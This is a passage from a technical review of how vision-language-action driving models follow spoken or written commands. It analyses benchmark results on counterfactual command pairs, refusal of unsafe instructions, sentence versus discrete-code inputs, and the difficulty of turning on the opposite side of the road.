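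Treating success on the two commands as independent is a simplification. An easy scene helps with both commands, which raises the number of pairs that a car with poor control completes, whereas a large difference in difficulty between the commands lowers it. You and colleagues write that success on only one command does not identify the cause of the failure, because a model may distinguish the commands but fail to execute one of them. They suggest passing the model's plan to a reliable controller, or a correct plan to the existing controller. Either experiment would help to separate failures to distinguish the commands from failures to execute them, but they report neither.

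### Why the relaxed criteria do not settle it

Language2Drive also has a relaxed verdict, which gives much higher scores. The last column shows the paired success rate expected if successes were independent, given the same single success rate.

| Model | Relaxed single success | Relaxed paired success | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 48.7% | 35.9% | 23.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42.2% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
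| LMDrive | 29.2% | 18.2% | 8.5% |
| OneVL | 25.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 19.8% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-Drive | 15.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

The relaxed verdict is too loose to show that SimLingo understood both commands in a third of the pairs but executed them badly. Depending on the task, a car can pass by having a suitable heading, being near the target or driving within a wider range of speeds. For parking, it can pass without stopping if its centre lies in an enlarged area around the bay and it is within 45 degrees of the correct direction. The car also no longer has to fail the criterion for the opposite command.

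One path can therefore count as a success for both commands. For example, a car that rolls past B204 and B205 might satisfy the relaxed rule for each. The limits of 50 and 0 no longer apply to a policy that ignores its command, and a high paired score could partly reflect overlap between the two criteria.

The relaxed criterion is more useful for single cases. At one junction, SimLingo met the relaxed criterion for a left turn with all three wordings but met the strict one with only the first, because the other two runs failed the safety check. In those two runs, SimLingo appears to have responded correctly to the command and then driven poorly. To count such cases across the benchmark, You and colleagues could keep the relaxed criterion for the requested command and restore the requirement that the run fail the criterion for the opposite command.

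### The same models in easier tests

Testing SimLingo without traffic gives a better idea of how much of its failure comes from execution. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 210 CARLA routes, with every traffic light green and all route information hidden. SimLingo followed 83.6% of commands to turn left, 80.4% to turn right and 45.9% to go straight. A car that ignored the commands would be unlikely to score above 80% on both left and right turns unless most of the junctions gave it little choice of direction. The criterion is generous, since a turn counts if the car ends up within 15 m of the correct endpoint.

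SimLingo completed none of the lane changes, although its developers had reported 83% in an open-loop test. The scoring may account for part of this. Once a car fails one command, all later commands on the route count as failures, and in the published examples the lane changes come after a turn or a merge. But when the commands were given as codes instead of sentences, SimLingo still completed only 15.2% of lane changes to the left and 6.9% to the right, so it seems to have trouble with the manoeuvre itself.

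*Cartender*, which shares at least two authors with Language2Drive, tests models without having them drive. It gives a model two feasible commands for the same recorded input and examines the predicted paths. It also measures how far a path moves when the command is removed.

| Model | Both commands carried out | Average shift without the command |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 50.0% | 2.51 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 21.1% | 0.06 m |
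| LMDrive | 3.2% | 0.18 m |

The models used different data and input formats, so the rows are not a ranking. SimLingo carried out both commands in half of these pairs, compared with 1% in Language2Drive, and its path depended strongly on the command. Most of its failures in Language2Drive, the stricter benchmark, therefore probably arise after it has registered the command.

LMDrive, by contrast, comes closer to ignoring language. Commands from other scenes raised its average waypoint error by only 0.011, and in Language2Drive it repeatedly completed one command of a pair but never the other. Still, it does not ignore language completely, since misleading text on short routes lowered its driving score in *ICR-Drive* by much more than a paraphrase did. A small average change can also hide a strong response at the few moments when the command matters.

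*Cartender* also shows that fulfilling one command is weak evidence that a model follows language, unless the model is also tested with a second command in the same scene. Its control model, which receives no language and never changes its path, fulfilled 20.4% of the requests.

### Predicted paths that barely change

Language2Drive has its own open-loop tests, in which poor steering or braking cannot affect the result. Each path must also fail the criterion for the opposite instruction, so a model that ignores the command cannot succeed on a pair unless its output varies at random. The last column again gives independent chance.

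| Dataset | Model | Single success | Paired success | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | DriveMA-2B | 38.4% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| WOD-E2E | Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning | 35.1% | 0% | 12.3% |
| WOD-E2E | Fast-dDrive | 34.9% | 0% | 12.1% |
| WOD-E2E | Qwen-Drive, supervised training | 34.4% | 0% | 11.9% |
| nuScenes | UniDriveVLA | 16.7% | 0% | 2.8% |
| nuScenes | Impromptu-VLA | 15.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
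| nuScenes | OpenDriveVLA | 13.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| nuScenes | OmniDrive | 7.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| NAVSIM | DriveMA-2B | 8.6% | 0% | 0.7% |
| NAVSIM | AutoVLA | 3.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| NAVSIM | OneVL | 3.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| NAVSIM | Qwen-Drive, ReCogDrive | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On nuScenes and NAVSIM, as on CARLA, the models followed single commands too rarely for the lack of complete pairs to mean much. On WOD-E2E, a set of recorded drives from Waymo, they satisfied more than a third of the commands. If success on one command were independent of success on its opposite, DriveMA-2B would have completed about 35 of the 241 pairs tested, and Fast-dDrive about 29. DriveMA-2B completed three, and Fast-dDrive completed none.

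Unequal difficulty could explain some of this gap. The 241 pairs contrast stopping with keeping going, or driving slowly with driving at normal speed. A stop succeeds only if it ends within 2 m of a point that the model is not given, so a model could stop when told to and still fail. Measuring the distance between the model's two predicted paths avoids this problem because it does not depend on the success threshold.

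WOD-E2E supplies three rated paths for some moments, so a counterfactual command can have its own reference path. You et al. wrote opposite commands for 441 pairs of these paths. The two references differ by 3.96 m on average over five seconds, but switching the command changed the four models' predicted paths by only 0.18 to 0.36 m. Whatever the models understood of the commands had little effect on the paths they predicted. If these differences came entirely from a steady difference in speed, the references would be about 5.4 km/h apart and the predictions 0.2 to 0.5 km/h.

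The small distances between the two predictions are the strongest evidence in Language2Drive that models ignore the instructions. The comparison requires no estimate of chance, and a poor controller cannot have caused the result. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because it would normally make the predictions differ more.

You et al. also counted how many pairs pointed the right way, which required each predicted path to be more than 0.5 m closer to its own reference than to the other one. By the triangle inequality, a pair can pass only if its two predictions differ by more than 0.5 m. Between two and six pairs per model passed. This result mostly follows from the small distances between the predictions, so it adds little to them.

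The first of two remaining limits is the choice of commands. Only 14 of the 441 pairs offer a choice between turning and going straight. Of the rest, 175 concern speed, 112 stopping, 112 the car's side-to-side position and 28 turning or waiting. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) applies the same method to turns at real junctions.

The other limit is that most driving VLAs take codes or sentences from fixed templates, as Xie et al. point out, so an unfamiliar sentence may have little effect on them even if they respond well to their usual command. You et al. planned controls with empty and swapped sentences on nuScenes, which would show whether the text affects the models at all, but they report no results from them.

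### Reconstructed real scenes

For a closed-loop test with realistic images, You and colleagues used AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real recordings. The test has 30 pairs of opposite commands, with one wording each. The command arrives 1.7 seconds into the run, and the car usually has 5.3 seconds to carry it out. The driving score here is how far the car gets along the reference path before the deadline while staying within 5 m of it, as a share of the path's length. The last two columns give the median distance between the cars in a pair's two runs and, for the 21 pairs about speed, the median difference in speed.

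| Model | SISR | CFPS | Safe runs | Driving score | Distance | Speed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 13.3% | 0% | 93.3% | 97.1 | 0.23 m | 0.46 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11.7% | 0% | 100% | 97.2 | 0.15 m | 0.21 km/h |
| SimLingo | 6.7% | 3.3% | 68.3% | 83.1 | 2.61 m | 3.51 km/h |
| AutoVLA | 1.7% | 0% | 41.7% | 76.9 | 2.25 m | 3.54 km/h |
| Qwen-Drive | 0% | 0% | 43.3% | 69.2 | 0.31 m | 0.48 km/h |
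| Impromptu-VLA | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 68.9 | 3.07 m | 4.36 km/h |
| OneVL | 0% | 0% | 43.3% | 43.8 | 0.36 m | 0.25 km/h |
| ReCogDrive | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 43.6 | 0.10 m | 0.07 km/h |

Alpamayo 1.5 drove safely in every run, but opposite commands usually left its path and speed almost unchanged. In one scene, one command called for keeping its lane and the other for moving to the left lane. It stayed in its lane both times but received a driving score of 100 in both runs, because a car in the next lane can still be within 5 m of the reference path.

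SimLingo, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA changed their driving much more, but only SimLingo completed a pair of commands, one for 3 to 7 km/h and one for 8 to 12 km/h. A large difference between two runs may come from the wording, chance or unstable driving. You et al. repeated some SimLingo runs with the same command but don't report the results, which would show how much of its 2.61 m difference is noise.

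Some of the speed commands are also unreasonably precise. In one pair, the target is either 20.25 to 21.75 km/h or 22.25 to 23.75 km/h over 1.5 m of road, which the car crosses in about a quarter of a second. No passenger would notice whether the car complied, and missing the target range is not evidence that a model ignores language. The nearly identical speeds of the two Alpamayo models are better evidence, but only about speed. A model that ignores a requested speed may still respond to "turn left".

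### Three wordings of the same command

The three wordings of each command in the CARLA test differ only slightly. One left turn, for example, also appears as "Take the left turn at the junction". No model completed both commands of a pair in all three wordings. The table counts the 128 commands by how often each model completed them:

| Model | At least once | With all three wordings | With only one or two |
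|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| SimLingo | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Among commands completed at least once, results varied across wordings for 60% of SimLingo's and 75% of Alpamayo's. You et al. call these successes fragile. But each wording was run only once, so the wording may not have caused the variation. A car that completes a manoeuvre two times out of three, whatever the wording, would show mixed results for about 69% of the commands it completes at least once, which is close to both models' figures.

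The relaxed verdicts also suggest that wording did not cause the changes in strict results. SimLingo passed 61, 64 and 62 of the 128 commands with the three wordings, and Alpamayo passed 52, 55 and 55. SimLingo's relaxed result differed between wordings for only seven commands. The cars' general behavior was therefore fairly stable, and the strict results may have changed because of small differences in execution. Repeating the same sentence several times would settle the question. LMDrive's steadier results don't show that it understands commands better, because a car that always does the same thing, whatever the command, would also be consistent.

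### Commands the car should refuse

Language2Drive includes six extra cases in which obeying the instruction would be wrong. In two, the instruction is to park in an occupied bay. In the other four, it is to overtake dangerously, drive less than one second behind another vehicle, drive at 14 m/s or more where the limit is lower, or cut in unsafely. The correct response is to refuse in two cases, use a safe fallback in two, and carry out a safer version of the request in the remaining two.

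The six main models made 36 runs in total. They obeyed the prohibited command in only three, two by Alpamayo and one by Impromptu-VLA, but only seven runs were safe. In at least 26 runs, therefore, the car was unsafe without obeying the command. SimLingo never obeyed and was never safe. LMDrive was safe in five of its six runs.

Only three runs produced the fully correct response, and all three were refusals, two by LMDrive and one by Qwen-Drive. None of the 24 runs that required a fallback or a safer alternative succeeded. Even the refusals are doubtful, because without matching harmless commands for comparison, a car that refuses looks the same as one that often stands still. Qwen-Drive made almost no progress even on ordinary routes.

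Xie and colleagues addressed this by testing obedience and refusal together. In addition to their traffic-free routes, they built 150 routes where the command becomes dangerous at a particular moment, such as a command to speed up while a pedestrian is crossing. SimLingo's prompt can include a marker that emphasises either following instructions or safety, so they tested the model with each emphasis. Their own model, SafeDriveVLA, first decides whether to follow the command fully, cautiously or not at all.

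| Model | Safe commands followed | Dangerous routes driven successfully | Collisions on dangerous routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.4% | 36.7% | 66 |
| SimLingo, emphasis on instructions | 55.6% | 12.7% | 166 |
| SimLingo, emphasis on safety | 55.6% | 38.0% | 60 |
| SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 67.3% | 38 |

Emphasizing instructions raised SimLingo's rate of following safe commands by about three percentage points but added 100 collisions. A test with only safe commands would have shown a small improvement. SafeDriveVLA did better on both measures but still had 38 collisions in 150 routes. Its developers designed the benchmark, which draws its commands from fixed lists of phrases.

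## Spoken directions on real roads

On a real road, instructions come from a navigation app or from someone in the car. They usually arrive well before the turn, and some, such as "right here", make sense only at that spot. Most driving data contain no such speech, so researchers have had to add it to old recordings or record it themselves. In the most detailed test on researchers' own recordings, from November 2026, one vision-language-action model (VLA) followed 89% of the alternative turn commands it received as a code and 34% of those it received only as a sentence. The same study shows that a model can predict a driver's path much better after training on spoken directions and still make almost no use of the words.

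### Instructions added to recorded drives

Roy, Perisetla and colleagues (2024) created *doScenes* by adding written instructions to the 1,000 clips of nuScenes. Five annotators watched the clips and applied what the group calls the taxi test, which asks what, if anything, a passenger would have had to tell a taxi driver to get the driving shown in the video. Annotators could write several instructions for one clip, or none if the car only waited at a red light or followed its lane. One instruction reads, "Turn left, then slow down and turn slightly right to avoid road obstruction."

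Each instruction has tags that show whether it refers to static or dynamic objects. "Stop at the blue sign" has a static reference and "follow the white van" a dynamic one, and an instruction can have both tags or neither. The correct path behind a van depends on where the van goes next, so Roy and colleagues argue that open-loop tests cannot evaluate instructions with dynamic references. The tags also help match instructions to a model's inputs, since a planner that receives only a map cannot locate a white van.

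The annotators wrote the instructions knowing how each drive ended, and Roy and colleagues call these instructions a proxy for what a passenger would have said. The instructions also describe where to drive but seldom how fast. Each clip lasts 12 seconds, long enough at city speeds for the car to reach a different scene where the instruction no longer applies.

Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) ran the first planning test with these instructions in *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*. They used OpenEMMA, an open planner built on a general vision-language model. OpenEMMA describes the scene, lists the most important road users and states the car's planned action. It then predicts ten steps of speed and curvature from the front camera and the car's past motion. They inserted the instruction into the scene-description prompt, added "Always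 prioritize the passenger's instruction unless it is unsafe", and did not retrain the model.

The group kept only the 1,423 of 3,924 annotations that called for something the car would not have done anyway. The table gives the average displacement error in metres, with the best, average and worst results for scenes that had several instructions.

| Scenes | No instruction | Best instruction | Average instruction | Worst instruction |
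|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 | 6,201 | 10.0 | 78.5 | 151.4 |
| Without the highest 2.5% of errors | 2.879 | 2.732 | 2.929 | 3.11 |

The paper's main result is that average error was 98.7% lower with instructions, falling from 6,201 m to 78.5 m. Nearly all of this reduction comes from about 20 scenes. An average of 6,201 m implies an error of around 250 km in each of these scenes without an instruction, and the same calculation gives about 3 km with one. No car covers either distance in a few seconds, so a simple speed limit on the output would have rejected these paths in both conditions.

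Many of the extreme failures occurred where the car stood still for a long time. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that instructions such as "Go straight when the stoplight turns green" led the model to keep waiting. That could be a real benefit, but the model's output varies from run to run and the paper reports no repeated runs without an instruction, so it is hard to say how many of the failures would have disappeared anyway.

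Without the extreme cases, the average instruction raised the error by about 2%. The paper also reports an improvement of up to 5.1% over the run without an instruction, but this uses the best instruction for each scene, chosen after the results were known. Picking the lowest of several varying results reduces the error even if the words have no effect. Picking the worst instruction instead raises the error by 8%.

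The wording of the instruction mattered in one direction more than the other:

| Instructions | Error without instruction | Error with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No object mentioned | 3.014 m | 3.397 m |
| Static object only | 3.054 m | 3.027 m |
| Moving object only | 2.830 m | 2.764 m |
| Static and moving objects | 2.829 m | 2.783 m |
| Up to 4 words | 3.001 m | 3.323 m |
| 9 to 12 words | 2.916 m | 2.887 m |
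| 19 words or more | 2.795 m | 2.784 m |

Commands that mention no object, such as "Go straight", raised the error by 13%, and very short ones raised it by 11%. When told to turn, the model may have started too early because the instruction applied to the whole clip, but displacement error doesn't reveal this. The improvements for longer sentences and for sentences with objects are at most 2.3% and have no error bars. A detailed sentence from someone who has watched the drive may also help simply because it describes more of the path.

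### Before the action and after it

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer examine this difference in timing in *Instructions Before Actions*. They write S for the situation just before an instruction takes effect, including the camera images and the ego history, and A for the drive that follows. L is an instruction spoken before the manoeuvre, and L′ is a label that someone writes after watching it. U stands for causes missing from the recording, such as the driver's destination.

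Their notation comes from Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a method for reasoning about causes that also gave doScenes its name. The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, instead of just observing that it has that value. For a label written afterwards,

P(A | do(L′ = ℓ′), S) = P(A | S),

because changing the label cannot change a drive that is already over. The label can still predict the drive, so in general

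P(A | L′ = ℓ′, S) ≠ P(A | S).

A dataset might contain 100 recordings from one junction, 50 of left turns and 50 of right turns, each correctly labelled "turn left" or "turn right". The label then predicts the turn perfectly. If someone swapped all the labels, the recordings would still show 50 left turns and 50 right turns.

A spoken instruction comes before the driver's action and can influence it, so P(A | do(L = ℓ), S) can differ from P(A | S). Recordings alone don't show by how much, because the destination (U) determines both what the navigation app says and what the driver does. For example, someone driving home with the app running would turn left at the usual corner even if the app were silent. The observed probability P(A | L = ℓ, S) equals the causal one only under strong assumptions, above all that S contains every common cause of the instruction and the action.

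These equations describe the human driver, not the model. Whether an instruction was recorded during the drive or written afterwards, the training data consist of a situation, some words and a path, and a model may well learn to obey "turn left" from labels written afterwards. Robotics researchers deliberately relabel finished movements, and the turn codes in nuScenes are also derived from the finished path. However, an annotator can mention things that became visible only later, and a developer who uses the label has to choose when the model receives it, whereas a recorded instruction comes with the time it was given, often long before the turn is close enough to appear in the predicted path.

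To compare the two kinds of language directly, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer had four people write labels for the pair's recordings. They plan to train identical models on the same videos with app instructions, these labels or no instructions. They have not reported results, so it is unknown whether instructions spoken before the action produce models that follow instructions better.

### The same turns described by an app and a passenger

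For these recordings the researchers built ADVLAT-Engine, which puts a front camera, a satellite positioning receiver, a passenger microphone and the phone's navigation audio on a common clock. An instruction becomes active only when the speaker has finished it, so each training example contains only words the driver had already heard. The instruction stays active until the car completes the manoeuvre or the same speaker gives a new one.

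The researchers first played the same 48 routes through Waze, Apple Maps and Google Maps, and compared the 170 manoeuvres that all three announced. Waze gave a distance for 79% of them, and Apple and Google each did so for 48%. Apple and Google each mentioned a fixed object, such as a stop sign, in about two thirds of cases, compared with 38% for Waze. Apple's first prompt came a median of 468 m before the manoeuvre, and Google's 259 m. A model trained on Waze would need to judge distances more often, and one trained on Apple or Google would need to find more objects, but the researchers trained only on Google Maps.

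They then recorded 28 drives in which a passenger gave the directions while Google Maps ran silently, so its prompts are available for the same turns. The table covers the 87 manoeuvres for which both the passenger and Google Maps gave directions.

| Content of the instructions | Passenger | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Road name | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| Distance | 0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed object | 52.9% | 67.8% |
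| "Here", "now" and similar words | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Continue or follow the road | 36.8% | 1.1% |
| Median time from first instruction to end of manoeuvre | 22.8 s | 24.7 s |

The passenger named a road for one manoeuvre, while Google named one for 81. Both styles are difficult for a model with cameras but no map. To follow "Turn right onto Main Street", the model must read a street sign or recognise the street. With "right here", the passenger indicates the place only by when they speak. The command stays active until the turn is complete, so the model keeps receiving the same words and must work out from the images which opening the passenger meant.

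On matched manoeuvres, the passenger and the app gave their first instructions at nearly the same time, with a median difference of 0.3 seconds (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.0). This suggests that the passenger planned ahead about as far as the app did. But there was only one passenger, in one city. Another passenger might use street names all the time, so the percentages describe only this one.

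### Removing the passenger's words

The researchers tested four open models on the passenger drives: Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 Super, Qwen-Drive and Impromptu VLA. Impromptu VLA's developers did not train the released model on instructions, so it serves as a control. Each model predicted the path at 5,012 moments, once with the passenger's current instruction and once without. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on 17,687 examples from 54 other drives guided by Google Maps and repeated the test.

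The effect of the words is the displacement error over three seconds with the instruction, minus the error without it. A negative value means that the instruction helped. The last column shows how many of the recorded left and right turns each model predicted. (The error for the original Impromptu VLA is not available.)

| Model | Error with instruction | Error without | Effect, with 95% interval | Left / right turns predicted |
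|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue current speed and turning rate | – | 1.331 m | – | 60% / 54% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.887 m | 1.863 m | +0.024 (+0.001 to +0.052) | 30% / 6% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.775 m | 0.772 m | +0.003 (−0.010 to +0.018) | 83% / 83% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 1.381 m | 1.391 m | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.008) | 90% / 88% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.693 m | 0.686 m | +0.007 (−0.010 to +0.029) | 92% / 84% |
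| Qwen-Drive | 0.787 m | 0.833 m | −0.046 (−0.062 to −0.031) | 75% / 69% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.609 m | 0.661 m | −0.052 (−0.082 to −0.026) | 79% / 90% |
| Impromptu VLA | – | – | +0.008 (+0.001 to +0.018) | 0% / 1% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.554 m | 0.579 m | −0.025 (−0.032 to −0.017) | 81% / 80% |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by 23% to 59%. For Alpamayo 1.5, which improved most, the error fell by 1.11 m with the instruction and by 1.09 m without it, so about 98% of the improvement remained without the instruction. The training may have taught the model things other than how to follow instructions, such as how the road looks through this camera and how people drive in this city. Before fine-tuning, both Alpamayo models did worse than the simple rule in the first row, which suggests that they were poorly adapted to the recordings.

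The passenger's instructions also can't improve the prediction much at most of the tested moments. The first instruction came about 23 seconds before the end of the manoeuvre, but the test scores only the next three seconds of driving. If a turn takes five seconds, it enters that three-second window only in the last eight seconds. For the 15 seconds before that, the correct prediction is to drive on, whichever way the car will turn.

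Once the turn is close, the car's motion often reveals it. Extrapolating the current speed and turning rate, without images or words, correctly predicts 60% of left turns and 54% of right turns, so in more than half of the turns the car is already turning clearly enough to show the direction. In these cases H(c | o), the uncertainty about the command once the scene and the motion are known, is close to zero. A model that can use the command may therefore perform just as well without it.

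Qwen-Drive was the only original model whose error fell clearly when it was given the instruction, by about 6%. Part of that drop may come from a second input rather than the sentence itself. When the passenger gave a bare directive, such as a plain request to turn left, the researchers also gave Qwen-Drive a discrete command, a fixed code for the manoeuvre. For all other instructions, they set the code to "unknown".

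The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the same drives without instructions, a control needed to find out whether the instructions helped during training. The Qwen-Drive comparison is further complicated because Qwen-Drive's developers did not release their training code. The researchers had to reconstruct the training loss, and they switched the model from written reasoning to direct planning at the same time.

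### Changing the command at the stop line

The second test uses instructions for turns the driver did not make. For this test, the researchers recorded drives in which a synthetic voice announced the next manoeuvre, chosen at random from the legal ones, soon after the previous junction. The random choice prevents the driver's destination from determining both the instruction and the turn. The recordings contain 321 approaches to 117 junctions, and on 145 of those approaches the driver could be told to go left, right or straight on.

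The researchers froze each recording 15, 5 and 0 m before the stop line. They kept the images and the ego history the same and gave the model every legal command in turn. A predicted path counts as a turn if its final heading differs from the current one by more than 30 degrees. Only the counterfactual commands enter the score, which leaves 466 requests at each distance. With M(Sᵢ, ℓᵢ) for the manoeuvre that the model predicts and m(ℓᵢ) for the one requested, the accuracy and the gain are

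Acc = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(Sᵢ, ℓᵢ) = m(ℓᵢ)]

Gain = 100 × (Acc − Acc₀),

where the term in brackets counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Acc₀ is the accuracy of the path that the model predicts without any instruction, scored against the same requests.

The gain matters because a model's output can match a request by accident. Impromptu VLA reached 29% accuracy at 15 m with a gain of zero. It almost never predicts a turn, so it is right whenever the request is "go straight", which should be about a third of the time here. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain in percentage points in brackets. In the parked version, the researchers repeated the last image and set the motion history to zero, as if the car had been standing at the line.

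| Model | 15 m | 5 m | 0 m, as driven | 0 m, parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 (+2) | 27 (+2) | 23 (+1) | 27 (0) |
| After fine-tuning | 24 (+4) | 13 (+3) | 1 (0) | 19 (0) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32 (+8) | 10 (+2) | 2 (0) | 15 (−1) |
| After fine-tuning | 55 (+31) | 25 (+18) | 4 (+3) | 34 (+15) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43 (+19) | 34 (+21) | – | – |
| After fine-tuning | 42 (+17) | 35 (+22) | 45 (+42) | 59 (+33) |
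| Qwen-Drive, sentence and code | 78 (+54) | 89 (+77) | 93 (+86) | 21 (+15) |
| Impromptu VLA | 29 (0) | 27 (0) | 29 (0) | 0 (0) |
| After fine-tuning | 29 (0) | 14 (−1) | 7 (+4) | 0 (0) |

(At the stop line, the paper prints exactly the same figures for Qwen-Drive with and without the code. Its text attributes the 93% to the version with the code, so the table leaves the other cells empty.)

Fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super shows that removing the instruction is not enough to test whether a model uses it. The passenger's words had no measurable effect on its average error, yet 15 m from the line it followed 55% of counterfactual commands, a gain of 31 points. It apparently learned to use the command where it changes what the car should do. In fine-tuned Impromptu VLA, by contrast, the words lowered the error by a small but clear amount but rarely changed which exit it took. They may have affected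 its speed, for example, although its three-second prediction can also end before a turn becomes visible.

NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) advertises that commands such as "turn left in 200m" can steer Alpamayo 1.5, and suggests giving the model different commands to explore alternative outcomes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* makes the same suggestion for Alpamayo 2 Super. At these junctions, the original models would have produced few alternatives, since the command raised their accuracy by at most eight points. But the researchers did not test the models as NVIDIA intends them to run. The setup in NVIDIA's model card uses six cameras for trajectories, including two that face left and right. The researchers had only a front camera and gave Alpamayo 2 Super black images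 for the rest. Close to the stop line, a side street can lie partly outside the front view. The researchers' paper also does not mention using NVIDIA's optional guidance setting for navigation.

As in NavControl, some failures near the line may be reasonable because the car is already going too fast or is in the wrong lane for the requested turn. A high score can also include turns that no car could drive. Qwen-Drive's 93% at the line counts every path with the requested heading, even those that leave the road.

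### The pull of the car's own motion

As the car approaches the line, the share of counterfactual commands that fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super follows drops from 55% to 25% and then to 4%. Without any instruction, its paths would match these commands 24%, 7% and 1% of the time. Both rates fall because the recorded approach increasingly reveals what the driver was about to do. A car slowing down in the right-hand lane is probably going to turn right, and a model that predicts human driving well has learned to rely on such cues. At the line, the model almost always continues the driver's manoeuvre, whatever the command.

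Path error on nuScenes shows the same reliance on motion. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, the planner VAD had an average error of 1.25 m without information about the car's motion and 0.37 m with it.

The parked test shows that the history also affects how models treat the command. The researchers replaced the recorded approach with a standing car but kept the same commands and final image. The gain of fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super rose from 3 to 15 points, and the average difference between its final headings for "left" and "right" grew from 7 to 40 degrees. This doesn't isolate the effect of the ego history, because the earlier images changed too. To separate the two, the researchers propose changing the motion while keeping the images, and vice versa.

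With the code, Qwen-Drive's accuracy instead fell from 93% with the history as driven to 21% with a parked history, plausibly because the model predicts that a stationary car will stay stationary, so its path contains no turn. A car with this fault might follow commands well in moving traffic but fail to start a turn after waiting at a red light. After fine-tuning, Qwen-Drive did better from a standstill (59%) than on the move (45%), so the effect of a parked history depends on the training as well as the model.

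All of these tests are open-loop, so it is hard to tell how much the motion history would matter in real driving. A car that receives "turn left" 20 seconds before the junction can slow down and change lanes, and its history will then agree with the command. In the frozen recordings, the history always comes from the manoeuvre the human driver chose, which makes the test at the line harder than normal use. But if the model fails to react at first in real driving, each further second of driving straight can make it more likely to continue straight. Only a closed-loop test can show which happens more often.

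### Why a code can work where a sentence fails

When Qwen-Drive received the code, it followed 78% of the alternative commands at 15 m and 89% at 5 m. With the sentence alone, it followed 43% and 34%. The scenes, motion and requested manoeuvres were the same, so poor vision and the influence of the ego history cannot explain the difference. The model can plan these turns but often does not when it receives only the sentence.

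The design described in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) suggests a likely reason. The model has two main parts, a vision-language model that processes images and text, and a planner that generates the path. The navigation code appears in the text prompt in a fixed form such as "[GO STRAIGHT]". It also goes directly to the planner, where it helps set the scale and offset of the values in each of the 32 layers. A free-form sentence appears only in the prompt, so it can influence the path only through the results that the vision-language model stores for the planner, where they are mixed with the results for twelve camera images.

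Training reinforces this difference. The developers kept the vision-language model fixed while they trained the planner, first on 2.83 million recorded examples and then with rewards. The planner learned what the codes mean from these examples, and the developers balanced the NAVSIM scenes across the codes for the reward training. Training put much less pressure on the planner to learn how "take the next left" differs from "carry on" in the stored results. The ego history is even more prominent in the inputs than the code. It appears in the prompt, the planner receives it again with every point of the path, and the car's current state enters every layer alongside the code.

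The researchers' fine-tuning on app sentences did not close the gap. Qwen-Drive's accuracy with a sentence stayed at 42% and 35%, while Alpamayo 2 Super gained much more from the command after training on the same drives than it had before. One test of each model is not enough to tell whether architecture, training method or model size caused the difference.

The strong results with a turn code are compatible with the very low scores in tests that supply only sentences. In Language2Drive, You and colleagues deliberately withheld turn codes, the input the planner responds to best, and Qwen-Drive completed none of the test's pairs in CARLA. Most of the commands there aren't about which exit to take, so a code for left, straight or right would help little anyway. The stop-line test is also easier, since it needs only a heading in a single prediction from a real recording.

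Even sentences alone raised Qwen-Drive's accuracy at the junctions by about 20 points at both distances. The model's response near junctions may therefore be stronger than the very small average response that *Cartender* measured for it.

For simple turns, a program could convert the passenger's sentence into the code before it reaches the planner. That would probably help Qwen-Drive more than the fine-tuning did, but much of what passengers say has no code. In the passenger test, the researchers had to send "unknown" for everything except bare directives. They also hope, among other uses, that passengers will be able to ask the car to move to a particular building entrance, which requires the model to understand the sentence.

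## Models trained on one side of the road and tested on the other

A code for "right" may reach the planner more reliably than a sentence does, but neither specifies which side of the road to drive on. "Turn right" means the same direction in Boston and Singapore, but the car has to follow a different path because traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. A policy trained in Boston could turn right in Singapore as commanded and end up facing oncoming cars. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much the change of side matters, partly because some policies use camera images and others receive a map.

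### The same command on each side

In a simple example, two streets cross at a right angle, each with one 3.5 m lane per direction. A car arrives from the south and turns right. It starts to steer 8 m before the centre of the junction and has straightened out 8 m east of it.

| | Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the turn | 6.25 m | 9.75 m |
| Length of the turn | 9.8 m | 15.3 m |
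| Duration at 15 km/h | 2.4 s | 3.7 s |
| Lane to enter | The near one | The far one |
| Oncoming traffic | Does not cross the car's path | Has priority over the car |

A car turning right in right-hand traffic stays close to the corner and mainly has to watch for pedestrians and cyclists, but in left-hand traffic it crosses the oncoming lane and needs a gap. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 50 m during the turn.

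A policy that learned the tight right turn in right-hand traffic might repeat it in left-hand traffic, which would put the car 3.5 m to the right of the correct lane, in oncoming traffic. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's stop-line test would count this as a successful right turn because it checks only the heading. NavControl's measure should not, because it requires the path to end on a lane of the commanded route.

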